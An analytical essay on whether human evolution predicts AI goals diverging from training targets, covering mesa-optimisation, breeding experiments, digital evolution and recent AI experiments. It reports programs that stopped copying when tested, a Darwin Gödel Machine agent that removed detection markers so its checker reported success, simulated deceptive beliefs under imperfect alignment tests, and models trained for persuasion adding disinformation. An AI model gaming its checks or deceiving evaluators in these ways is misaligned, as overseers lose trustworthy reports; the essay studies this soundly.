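*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument its standard technical form. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions, plans or designs for those that score well by some standard stored inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that lower the loss. If the resulting network also searches, for instance by comparing plans, there are two optimisers with two standards. Gradient descent's standard is the training signal, called the base objective. The network ranks its plans by its own standard, called the mesa-objective, which no programmer wrote.

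Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, so training does not favour either aim. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. An agent that heads for the red objects there can still navigate the maze well, but it is no longer doing what was intended. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment.

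They also explain why training might produce a network that searches at all. Suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which calls for different behaviour, and the training process can do a total amount of searching P. It can spend all of P on working out good responses in advance, divided among the N situations. Or it can spend part of it, f(x), on building a system that does an amount x of its own searching in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then receives

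(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P = 100 and f(x) = x² (invented values), the best choice with two situations is x = 1, which gives 50.5, compared with 50 without any inner search. With 20 situations, the best choice is x = 10, which gives 10 instead of 5. Varied environments therefore favour systems that work things out for themselves. Plants follow simple responses that evolution set in advance, while humans can plan for situations that none of their ancestors met.

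The paper uses humans to illustrate the gap between the two standards. Natural selection is the first optimiser and the brain is the second, and when someone decides not to have children, the brain's aims may have prevailed. Hubinger and colleagues call this comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They also note that evolution selects DNA, which builds a brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. The indirect route favours compact, general-purpose designs, such as a brain that plans, so ordinary training lacks one of the pressures that may have produced human goals.

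### Sugar, sucralose and superhuman AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put more weight on evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they start with taste. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection gave them a liking for sweetness. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no nutritional value. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch, as a result that nobody could have predicted from the rule of selection alone.

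They expect training to work in the same indirect way. Developers cannot insert a wish to help people, so they reward signs of helpfulness, such as approval. An AI system with more power than it had in training might find that drugging people is the surest way to make them express happiness. Or it might have acquired an odd preference best satisfied by something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Hanson (2025) reviews the book and takes its central claim to be that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances.

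Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking why the gap might stay hidden. For early humans, a taste for sugar and fat led to a healthy diet. The difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became large only when technology made foods like Oreos and Doritos possible. By the same reasoning, an AI system tested in conditions like those of its training could look safe until it acquired new options.

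Heylighen holds that language models absorb human values from human text. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, the book's online supplement, replies that a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and that a system can likewise imitate friendliness without being friendly. That is true, but it shows only that such imitation is possible, and a model that reliably behaves in a friendly way would be useful whatever causes the behaviour. It is hard to know, however, whether the behaviour would continue in circumstances unlike those of the model's training.

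### Whether humans have failed by evolution's standard

Some critics deny that humans are an example of failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) measures success by the number of copies of the genes that define a species and concludes that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape. The order of magnitude is plausible, since only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees are left. A contributor to *Are humans misaligned with evolution* calls humanity an excellent example of success for the same reason.

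But natural selection favours a larger share of the population, not a larger population, as with the greedy wolves. Suppose that half the couples in a population have one child and half have three, that children grow up to have as many children as their parents did, and that the two groups never intermarry. The population stays the same size for one generation and then grows, while the one-child families' share of its genes falls from 50 per cent to 25, then 10, then less than 4. Selection works against those families even though the species is thriving. If the wish for a large family is partly heritable, low birth rates might not last for the same reason, although selection would need centuries and culture can change much faster.

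Shares can't settle the dispute either, because the shares within a species always add up to 100 per cent, however well the species as a whole is doing. The two sides are measuring different things. The total shows that human desires have so far led to a great many gene copies, even after farming, cities and modern medicine transformed human life. This counts against the view that a proxy must fail as soon as conditions change. But it does not show that people were trying to spread their genes. Farmers wanted food and doctors wanted their patients to live, and human genes were copied more as a result.

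In a looser version of the reply, which leaves genes out, natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever lasts, and humans may last a very long time and even settle other planets. But lasting is useful for almost any purpose, so a capable species would tend to survive whatever its goals were. The reply also offers little comfort about AI, because a lineage of AI systems could resemble humans in being extremely good at continuing to exist and still give its developers nothing they wanted.

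### Whether fitness is a target at all

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) questions the premise that selection optimised humans for fitness. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene, 48 carry one light and one dark copy, and 16 carry two dark copies. He breeds from all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, and each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies. The 120 light copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark ones become 2,600, so their fitnesses, in new copies per original copy, are 45 and 32.5. He is breeding the moths for lightness, and fitness is a measure of how strongly he favours it, so it would be odd to say that he is breeding them for fitness.

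The calculation is the same if birds do the selecting. Light moths were common in England until soot darkened the cities. Dark moths then had the advantage, and light ones returned when the air cleared, so "higher fitness" referred to dark colouring at one time and light colouring at another. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) gives Sotala some support. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that, under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

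Sotala concludes that we should compare people against the traits that selection favoured, such as wanting children and caring for them, and that by this comparison people have changed little. He disputes Yudkowsky's suggestion that contraception suddenly cut the link between sex and offspring. Foragers have long limited their families by infanticide or neglect. Anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, also tend to have fewer of them than farmers, who can put children to work. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any, while the other 78 per cent had or wanted children.

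These facts show that people have always weighed children against other things, but not that the effect on gene copies is the same as before. National averages far below 2.1 children per woman would have ended any small band of foragers that kept to them. A commenter on Sotala's essay argues that the analogy predicts this change in effect, because old desires persist while their consequences change. The commenter adds that abstract desires can also produce new behaviour. Fear of death and concern for others are ancient, but they led people to manufacture vaccines and eradicate smallpox only recently.

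The same commenter finds a flaw in the moth example. A breeder who likes light moths chooses the colour first, and that choice determines which moths are fit. In the wild, the colour depends on what helps moths survive and reproduce, so it is reasonable to call reproduction the constant criterion and colour a means to it. This seems right as a description of nature, but it doesn't support the idea that organisms should have been aiming at fitness, because for nearly all of evolution no organism could have represented it. Another commenter in the same discussion observes that a dragonfly's brain is too small to understand fitness, and that even a human who tried to calculate it would probably have made too many mistakes. Fixed desires for food and sex needed less brainpower and were more reliable.

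Unlike dragonflies, modern language models can describe what their developers want, but training still has to make them act on that description. Sotala thinks this should be easier than it was for evolution, because developers can train for one consistent goal from the start, whereas selection pressures kept changing and gave people many competing desires. The second commenter replies that developers cannot train for a goal alone. Training for human values also rewards every simpler rule that gives the same answers on the training examples, just as training in the mazes rewarded going to red things. How much this matters depends on how many such rules fit the examples, which Sotala's argument does not cover.

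### Whether training works like evolution

Quintin Pope (2023) accepts that human values differ greatly from genetic fitness but thinks the reasons are peculiar to evolution. His argument, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, won a prize. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a possible moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields and the methods that kept it safe stop working.

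Pope describes evolution as changing a population's genes slightly once per generation, while each brain learns on its own within that generation. At a cautious estimate of two changes per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion changes in 20 years. Genes supply the learning machinery and some built-in rewards, such as sweetness and relief from pain, but if a woman learns to prefer her career to having children, evolution does not correct her brain. In ordinary AI training, the developers' signal directly adjusts the weights that produced the behaviour, without this division between a slow outer process and a fast, unsupervised inner one.

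Pope also disputes comparing ancestral conditions to training and modern life to use after training. A modern person's brain develops from the start among shops, schools and contraceptives. In Pope's terms, ancient and modern humans are different training runs, so differences between them do not show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* proposes a different analogy, in which evolution corresponds to the engineers, the genome to the program code, learning during a lifetime to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained system.

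Even this closer analogy doesn't imply that a learner will pursue its own reward. Most people could predict that heroin would be intensely rewarding, but they avoid it because they have learned to care about other things. In this case, wanting something other than reward protects them.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, argues that Pope overstates his contrast. Reproduction does restrain culture, since monastic communities that forbid children limit their own size, but too slowly to keep modern culture in line with fitness. Developers could face a similar problem if their corrections were too weak or too late. The point about separate training runs does not reassure Mowshowitz either. If what a learner values depends mainly on the details of its experience, each new AI system, with new data and methods, could turn out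 differently from the last.

The contrast is also weaker for reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score. Training then uses the score to adjust the weights that produced those steps, which evolution doesn't do for a brain, but the score gives little information about which steps were good.

Pope's main point is nevertheless sound. Direct correction is a large difference between AI training and evolution, and anyone who argues from one to the other has to explain why it would not close the gap. But training can correct only behaviour that occurs during training and scores differently from the intended behaviour. The agent in the red-door mazes received direct correction throughout, and its training was still consistent with two aims. The maze argument does not rely on evolution, so it holds even if Pope is right about everything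 that makes evolution unusual.

Some critics would replace the evolutionary analogy with a different one. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training for a particular task to breeding. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, one speaker objects that people routinely train systems for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. This record is some evidence that trained systems will behave as intended on new inputs, because working systems constantly meet inputs that were not in their training data. It is weaker evidence about circumstances very different from training, which are the ones that concern Yudkowsky and Soares.

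### From a different goal to a danger

In the exchange below his essay, Sotala distinguished two arguments that he thought people often confuse. He accepted the weak argument, which is that behaviour may stop serving its original purpose when conditions change, so developers have no particular reason to expect that a trained goal will always hold. He rejected the strong argument, which is that evolution gives good reason to expect an AI system to depart so far from its goal that the goal becomes unrecognisable.

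Soares (2022) had earlier drawn a similar distinction in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, which first argues only that people do not literally pursue fitness. He asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible, which almost nobody would. He also asks whether you would stop loving your children if they gave up their genomes and moved to silicon. A commenter on the essay notes that in the late 1980s, evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the view that animals are fitness maximisers.

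Soares's second claim, which he admits is more controversial, is that the future would be bad if an AI system cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness. People value children among many other things, and he expects small mismatches to grow when a powerful system pursues its aims to an extreme. He answers the objection that evolution cannot want anything by saying that this makes matters worse. People feel no duty to evolution, and an AI system might likewise decide that human wishes were too muddled to count as clear goals, and not care about them anyway.

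Neither the gap nor the muddle is enough to make an AI system dangerous. The system's other aims would also have to conflict with people's needs, it would need the power to pursue them, and people would have to be unable to stop or retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares support the first condition with the example of orangutans, whose forests people clear without ill will because they want the land. This is evidence of what a powerful species can do to a weaker one when their needs conflict, but not that a gap between selection and desire caused the harm. Animals that pursued fitness perfectly would also take land from their rivals. Evolution also cannot show what happens when a designer notices the problem, because natural selection has no designer who could have noticed people using contraception.

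A gap between target and result can be welcome. People adopt unrelated children and give money to strangers abroad, which someone who strictly maximised the spread of their genes would do only for some advantage. A system that faithfully pursued its training signal could be very dangerous if the signal were human approval and drugging people were the easiest way to get it. Whether a system pursues its signal is therefore a separate question from whether it endangers people, and human evolution is mostly evidence about the first.

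### What a single historical case can support

The human case is enough to refute the claim that intense selection for a result always produces minds that aim at that result. Other animals also follow proxies that can fail in new surroundings. Male jewel beetles in Australia, for example, try to mate with brown beer bottles. But only humans have used science to rearrange their own environment on a large scale, so there is just one example of what intelligent creatures do with their inherited desires after such a change, which is too few to estimate a failure rate.

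Writers also chose humans as the example because humans are exceptional, which makes a large gap between target and result look more typical of evolution than it is. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which make up much more of life on Earth than people do and have no goals of their own to diverge from evolution's target. Humans may still be the best comparison for a highly capable AI system.

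Mowshowitz argues that if humans deliberately maximised their genetic fitness, everyone would have taken it as good news about training, so the fact that they don't should be at least some bad news. Pope answered that the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the outcome was for reasons that do not apply to AI. He was discussing the sudden jump in human abilities, but the same reasoning applies to human goals.

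Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that intense optimisation of any kind tends to produce minds with goals different from its target. Suppose also that, if this hypothesis is true, the human outcome was certain. If the outcome had only a 5 per cent chance when the hypothesis is false, observing it raises your probability for the hypothesis to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 90 per cent. If the peculiarities of evolution gave the outcome a 90 per cent chance anyway, your probability rises only to 32 per cent. If they made the outcome certain, as Pope in effect claims, your probability stays at 30 per cent.

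The lower figures seem closer to the truth. Animals could not represent genetic fitness, and evolution could not correct a brain as it learned, so it would have been surprising if people had come to want to spread their genes. Pope's claim of certainty goes slightly too far, because the argument from the mazes suggests that evolution and training share a cause of the gap. Both reward behaviour without determining which of several possible aims produced it. Human evolution is an example of what can result, but we need evidence from trained models to know how often it happens to them.

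## Selection experiments with animals and with programs

Nobody can rerun human evolution under a different selection criterion, but animal breeders can choose what to select for, keep unselected animals for comparison, and record what else changes. Computer scientists can do the same with programs, which reproduce much faster than animals, and can also read the programs' code.

### The breeder's equation

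Breeders predict their progress with a short formula:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average of the animals chosen as parents and that of the whole population. Heritability is the share of the differences between animals that comes from genes their young will inherit. The response is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

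Suppose that fox pups score 50 on average in a test of tameness, with a standard deviation of 10 (about two thirds of them score between 40 and 60). A breeder keeps the tamest 5 per cent of the males and the tamest 20 per cent of the females. If the scores follow a bell curve, these males average about 71 and the females 64. The parents' average is then 67.3, which is 17.3 points above the average for all pups, and this gap is called the selection differential. With a heritability of 0.35, the response is 0.35 × 17.3 = 6.1, so the next generation averages about 56. The other 11 points of the parents' advantage came from luck, upbringing and other things that pups do not inherit.

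Traits that nobody selected for can also change. Breeders call this a correlated response. If the genes that make a fox one point tamer also make it 20 grams lighter on average, selection that raises average tameness by 6.1 points will make the next generation about 120 grams lighter.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. He wanted to know why so many domestic animals have patchy coats, floppy ears and curled tails, which their wild relatives usually lack. He suspected that early breeders had chosen tame animals and got the other traits as side effects.

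Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. As Trut (1999) explains in *Early Canid Domestication*, the researchers did not train the foxes and kept human contact brief, so that any lasting change would be genetic. Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The researchers gave each fox a final score for tameness at seven or eight months and bred only from the tamest, which in later years were about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females. From cross-breeding, fostering and transplanting embryos between mothers, they estimated that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how foxes reacted to people.

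By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. The researchers had to add a new top class for them, the "domesticated elite". This class contained 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations.

The foxes' bodies changed too. After 12 generations, their blood levels of certain stress hormones were just over half those of a comparison group, and by about the thirtieth generation the levels had halved again. The foxes matured a month earlier and had slightly larger litters. White patches, floppy ears and curled tails began to appear in a minority between the eighth and tenth generations. Trut took these changes as support for Belyaev's idea that genes affecting tameness also regulate hormones and early development.

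Lord, Larson and colleagues challenged this interpretation in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019). They traced the founders' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. Farmers there had bred for white markings, and a 1922 photograph shows one of their foxes lying calmly in a man's arms. Some Canadian farm foxes had floppy ears even as adults. Most of the supposed side effects of Belyaev's selection therefore existed before he began. Lord and colleagues also compiled figures on how common several of the traits were in Siberia.

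| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

White patches and curled tails are clearly more common in the selected foxes. But both populations descend from few animals, and Lord and colleagues argue that chance alone could produce differences of this size. They also found no evidence that tamer foxes within the selected population were more likely to have these traits.

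Trut disputed the criticism in Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, though she accepted that some of the original farm foxes, less than 10 per cent, had not been very fearful or aggressive. Her team had also brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding, which makes extreme chance effects less likely. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* reports another reply, that signs of domestication in the founders cannot show that there is no domestication syndrome. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the critics' points about the foxes' origins but finds their criteria too strict.

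None of this casts doubt on the change in behaviour. People selected for friendliness and got it, which supports Boudry and Friederich's argument that selection by humans need not produce selfish creatures. The evidence about side effects is weaker, because a trait that becomes visible during selection may already have been present in the founders. An unselected group helps to rule this out only if it is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

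### Chickens that grow faster than their legs can bear

Breeders of broilers, the chickens raised for meat, have selected mainly for traits that lower the cost of production. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports that the birds' growth rate rose from 25 to 100 grams a day over about 50 years. For the survey, trained vets watched about 51,000 birds walk, in 176 flocks belonging to five large British producers, and scored each bird from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6 per cent scored 3 or worse, and 3.3 per cent could hardly walk. Farmers had already removed many of the lamest birds from these flocks.

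Birds with a score of 3 or more may well be in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites experiments in which lame chickens chose food containing painkillers and walked better after taking them.

The survey was not a breeding experiment, and growth depends on a bird's surroundings as well as its genes. Flocks walked better if they had longer periods of darkness, during which chickens eat less, or if their feed included whole wheat, which chickens digest slowly. Breed also mattered: the two main commercial types differed by an average of 0.24 points. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the main risk factors for poor walking were those linked to rapid growth.

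Later comparisons are less consistent. In *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics*, slower-growing broilers walked better than fast-growing ones, but the results for particular leg disorders were mixed. *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, a Danish study from 2026, examined birds that had died or farmers had put down, and found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production. Fast growth is therefore a major risk factor for leg problems in chickens, but probably not the only cause.

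Lameness in chickens is easy to see, but it persisted because most remedies would slow growth and reduce production. One of the five companies had far fewer lame birds than the others (8.5 per cent at first visits, against 23 to 30 per cent), so producers had some choice. An AI company could face a similar conflict if it could correct a known fault in its most popular model only by making the model less popular.

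### Hens selected by the cage

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. The breeder's equation predicts that breeding from the survivors will reduce these deaths only slowly, because the heritability of survival is low. *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* gives estimates of between 3.2 and 9.9 per cent. Selection can even increase deaths, because a hen may survive by attacking the others.

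Suppose an aggressive hen in a cage of nine raises her own chance of survival by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of each of the other eight by 3 points. A breeder who judges hens one at a time will prefer her. But in a cage of nine hens like her, each gains 10 points from her own aggression and loses 24 from the aggression of the others, a net loss of 14 points.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, avoided this by selecting whole cages. He housed hens with the same father together, then bred from all of a family or none of it, depending on how the group had performed. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, each cage held nine birds and performance was judged by survival and egg numbers. Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as among unselected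 hens that lived alone. This comparison does not show how unselected hens would have fared in group cages by then, so better care may explain some of the fall. But a fall this large in four generations is hard to explain without a strong genetic effect on how hens treat one another.

The same review describes older experiments in which researchers could raise or lower the population size of flour beetles by selecting whole groups, but not by selecting individual beetles. Selection among groups is usually weak in the wild, as with the greedy wolves, but a breeder can make it stronger by discarding entire cages in every generation.

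Both ways of choosing hens are meant to improve survival, but they reward different behaviour. Similarly, developers who score AI agents one at a time could favour agents that succeed at the expense of other agents or people outside the test. Muir's result suggests scoring the outcome for everyone affected, although experiments on hens cannot show how well this would work for software.

### Tierra and programs that passed tests without doing the task

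In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. He ran it on a simulated computer called Tierra, which made occasional copying errors and deleted old or faulty programs to free memory. Ray set no task and chose no winners, so the programs underwent natural selection, but in an environment he had built.

Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra, but the first time it ran without crashing, it produced programs of about 45 instructions that had lost the ability to copy themselves. These parasites, as Ray called them, used a neighbour's copying instructions instead, and they multiplied faster because they were shorter. Programs that resisted the parasites then spread, followed by others that took over a parasite's processing time and used it to copy themselves. Tierra supports the view, shared by Boudry, Friederich and Hendrycks, that unsupervised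 copying favours exploitation. It is weaker evidence about how such programs could escape human control, since Ray's organisms never left the simulated computer.

Tierra is one of the cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts compiled by Joel Lehman and many other researchers. Another comes from Charles Ofria, who was studying how self-copying programs cope with mutations and wanted to stop their copying speed from rising. He measured each new mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The speeds stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the population had come to include programs that stopped copying when they received those inputs but copied quickly everywhere else.

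Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the main environment. The programs that then spread performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could still gain speed afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking how fast programs copied themselves in the main environment and removing any that copied faster than their ancestors.

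The programs had no intentions and could not have understood what a test was. Ofria's filter removed fast copiers only if they looked fast when tested, so it selected for programs that passed the test.

Other cases in the collection involve a badly chosen measure. When the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims selected virtual creatures for speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. A system for repairing faulty software had to fix a sorting program and was scored on whether any items in the program's output were out of order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list.

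These stories prove that such things happen, but they do not show how often, because researchers retell surprising results and no one has counted the experiments that went as planned. Most of the cases also come from small programs and random mutations, so they are not evidence about current models.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system, replaces random mutation with a language model. It is the archive of self-modifying coding agents that Müller and his co-authors cite. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

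Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and its tools and instructions. The system picks a parent from the archive, giving better odds to agents that score well and have had few offspring. The parent examines records of its own attempts at the test tasks, proposes an improvement, and writes it into a copy of its code. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

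After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a routine that made several attempts and picked the best. Both the self-modification and the archive helped. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon slowed, and when the system kept only its latest working version, one bad change held back later versions. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

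The Polyglot results also show why the score used for selection should not be the final measure. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose by 24 points, from 14 to 38 per cent, but on the full set it rose by only 16.5 points. Some of the winner's advantage was evidently luck or specific to those 50 tasks, but most of it was real. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which it had never encountered. With a newer model, the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks the researchers tried, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent with the same model.

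In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the method to try to correct a common fault of language models, which sometimes invent records of tool use, such as test runs that never happened. A checking program searched the agent's logs for certain markers and lowered the agent's score if it found an invented record. One agent improved its score by removing the markers, against its instructions. The checker then reported success although the fault remained. The researchers caught this by inspecting the code changes.

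Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful behaviour in the main runs, where agents worked in isolated environments under time limits. The agents also could not edit the procedure for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues warned that repeated self-modification could amplify a fault that the tests do not measure.

Later systems change other parts of the process. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. This fits Harris's point that a program's own success is a poor guide to its descendants' success. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. Hyperagents, described in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), also lets the system edit the procedure that produces the modifications. As agents edit more of themselves, it becomes more important that they cannot edit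 the tests used to judge them.

### A simulation of selection by alignment tests

Developers also choose among models by testing their alignment, or whether they behave as people intend. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates what could happen over many generations if such tests are imperfect. Each "model" in the simulation is a fixed-size set of items that Eicher calls beliefs, not a real language model. Each belief has an alignment signal a, which is how good it looks on a test, and a true value v, which is how much good it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if a is positive and v is negative.

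A test consists of questions, each of which activates some of a model's beliefs. The score is the average signal of the activated beliefs, and it alone determines how many copies a model leaves:

expected copies are proportional to exp(β × score)

Here β is the strength of selection. If two models score 0.5 and 0.3, the better one leaves 1.2 times as many copies when β is 1 and about 20 times as many when β is 15. True value has no effect on copying except through its correlation with the signal, which Eicher calls ρ. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

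1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This is 25 per cent if the signal is uncorrelated with value (ρ = 0), about 10 per cent if ρ is 0.8, and zero if the signal is perfect.

Eicher ran each setting 50 times. Selection raised the average deceptive share from 25 to 35 per cent when the signal carried no information about value, but the share stayed at zero when the signal was perfect. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle faster and had little effect on where it settled, because models in this version could inherit beliefs but not acquire new ones.

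In another version, Eicher drew the beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When 10 per cent came from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up 32 per cent of the final population, and when half did, they made up 55 per cent. The 10 per cent includes only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 32 per cent includes all beliefs with a positive signal and a negative value, some of which came from the other clusters. The deceptive share was therefore above 10 per cent from the beginning. The final figures are also average shares of beliefs, and do not show how often an entire population became deceptive.

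Under strong selection (β = 15), adding mutation, which randomly replaced some beliefs with new ones, raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.96. But true value was −0.058 with weak selection and −0.083 with strong selection, so a developer looking only at scores would have seen large gains while the models became slightly worse. This is consistent with Harris's result that selection can favour capability and deception together.

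Eicher then compared several remedies with a baseline. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060 when used alone. Gradually improving the evaluators, so that the signal tracked value more closely, cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered scores by 0.10. Only the combination of both measures with mutation did well overall, raising true value by 0.122 and cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points. Eicher concludes that the combination also improved the test score significantly, but the reported change of −0.006 is indistinguishable from zero.

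An unchanged score matters little, because a test is meant to find models with high true value. Eicher did not try the measures in pairs, so it is harder to tell which part of the combination produced the result. Mutation alone raised scores by 0.15, so in the combination it may only have offset the drop that better evaluators caused. The simulation also assumes that beliefs act independently and that no single belief can be catastrophic. I would give little weight to its percentages and more to its demonstration that strong selection on an imperfect test can raise scores without raising true value.

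### What carries over to trained models

The breeder's equation can be applied to AI if the reliability of the test replaces heritability. An exact copy of a model keeps its whole advantage, so heritability in the biological sense is close to 1. But when a developer picks the best of several versions, its real advantage tends to be smaller than its test score suggests, because part of the score was luck. If the chosen version scores 10 points above average and 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences, the expected gain is 7 points.

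A link between a good trait and a bad one may be easier to break in a model than in an animal. Chicken breeders have to wait for birds that combine fast growth with sound legs, and such birds may be rare. Developers can instead measure a fault and train the model directly against it. This helps only with faults that they measure and are willing to correct.

Correlated responses are plausible in models because the same weights contribute to many behaviours, but the animal experiments cannot show which of a model's behaviours change together. The fox dispute suggests a way to find out. Belyaev could not start again with the same 130 foxes and select for something else, but researchers can train exact copies of one model on different signals and compare each copy with the original. This removes most of the doubt about which traits were present before selection.

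Ofria's programs needed many generations of random mutation before some of them passed his test by stopping. A language model might not need any, because it can read its instructions and may infer from them that someone is testing it. Experiments on language models are needed to measure how often that changes their behaviour.

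## Experiments on what training puts into AI models

Comparing a trained copy of a language model with the original can show whether a training signal makes the model treat people better or worse, or only improves its performance on a task in which people's interests don't count.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

A company that trains a model on market success is using that success as a proxy for benefit to customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured what such training does to two small, freely available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model read the description of an electronics product on Amazon and wrote two pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, all played by an OpenAI model, compared the pitches and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to make the majority's choice more probable. In a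 variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The other tasks were to win votes for political candidates and to attract attention to news stories on social media. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

The trained models then competed against their untrained originals, and another OpenAI model checked every message against its source. The table gives the results of training with text feedback. A trained model that had not improved would win 50 per cent of its contests.

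| Task and model | Contests won after training | What the checker looked for | Messages with it before training | Messages with it after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation of the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation of the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
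| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour increased in both models too. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to be truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), so the improvement in persuasion was not limited to the simulated customers.

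El and Zou report 188.6 per cent more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but the absolute increase is smaller than that may suggest, at about 31 posts in every thousand. Their abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With text feedback alone, the 14.0 per cent rise accompanied a sales gain of 5.9 points.

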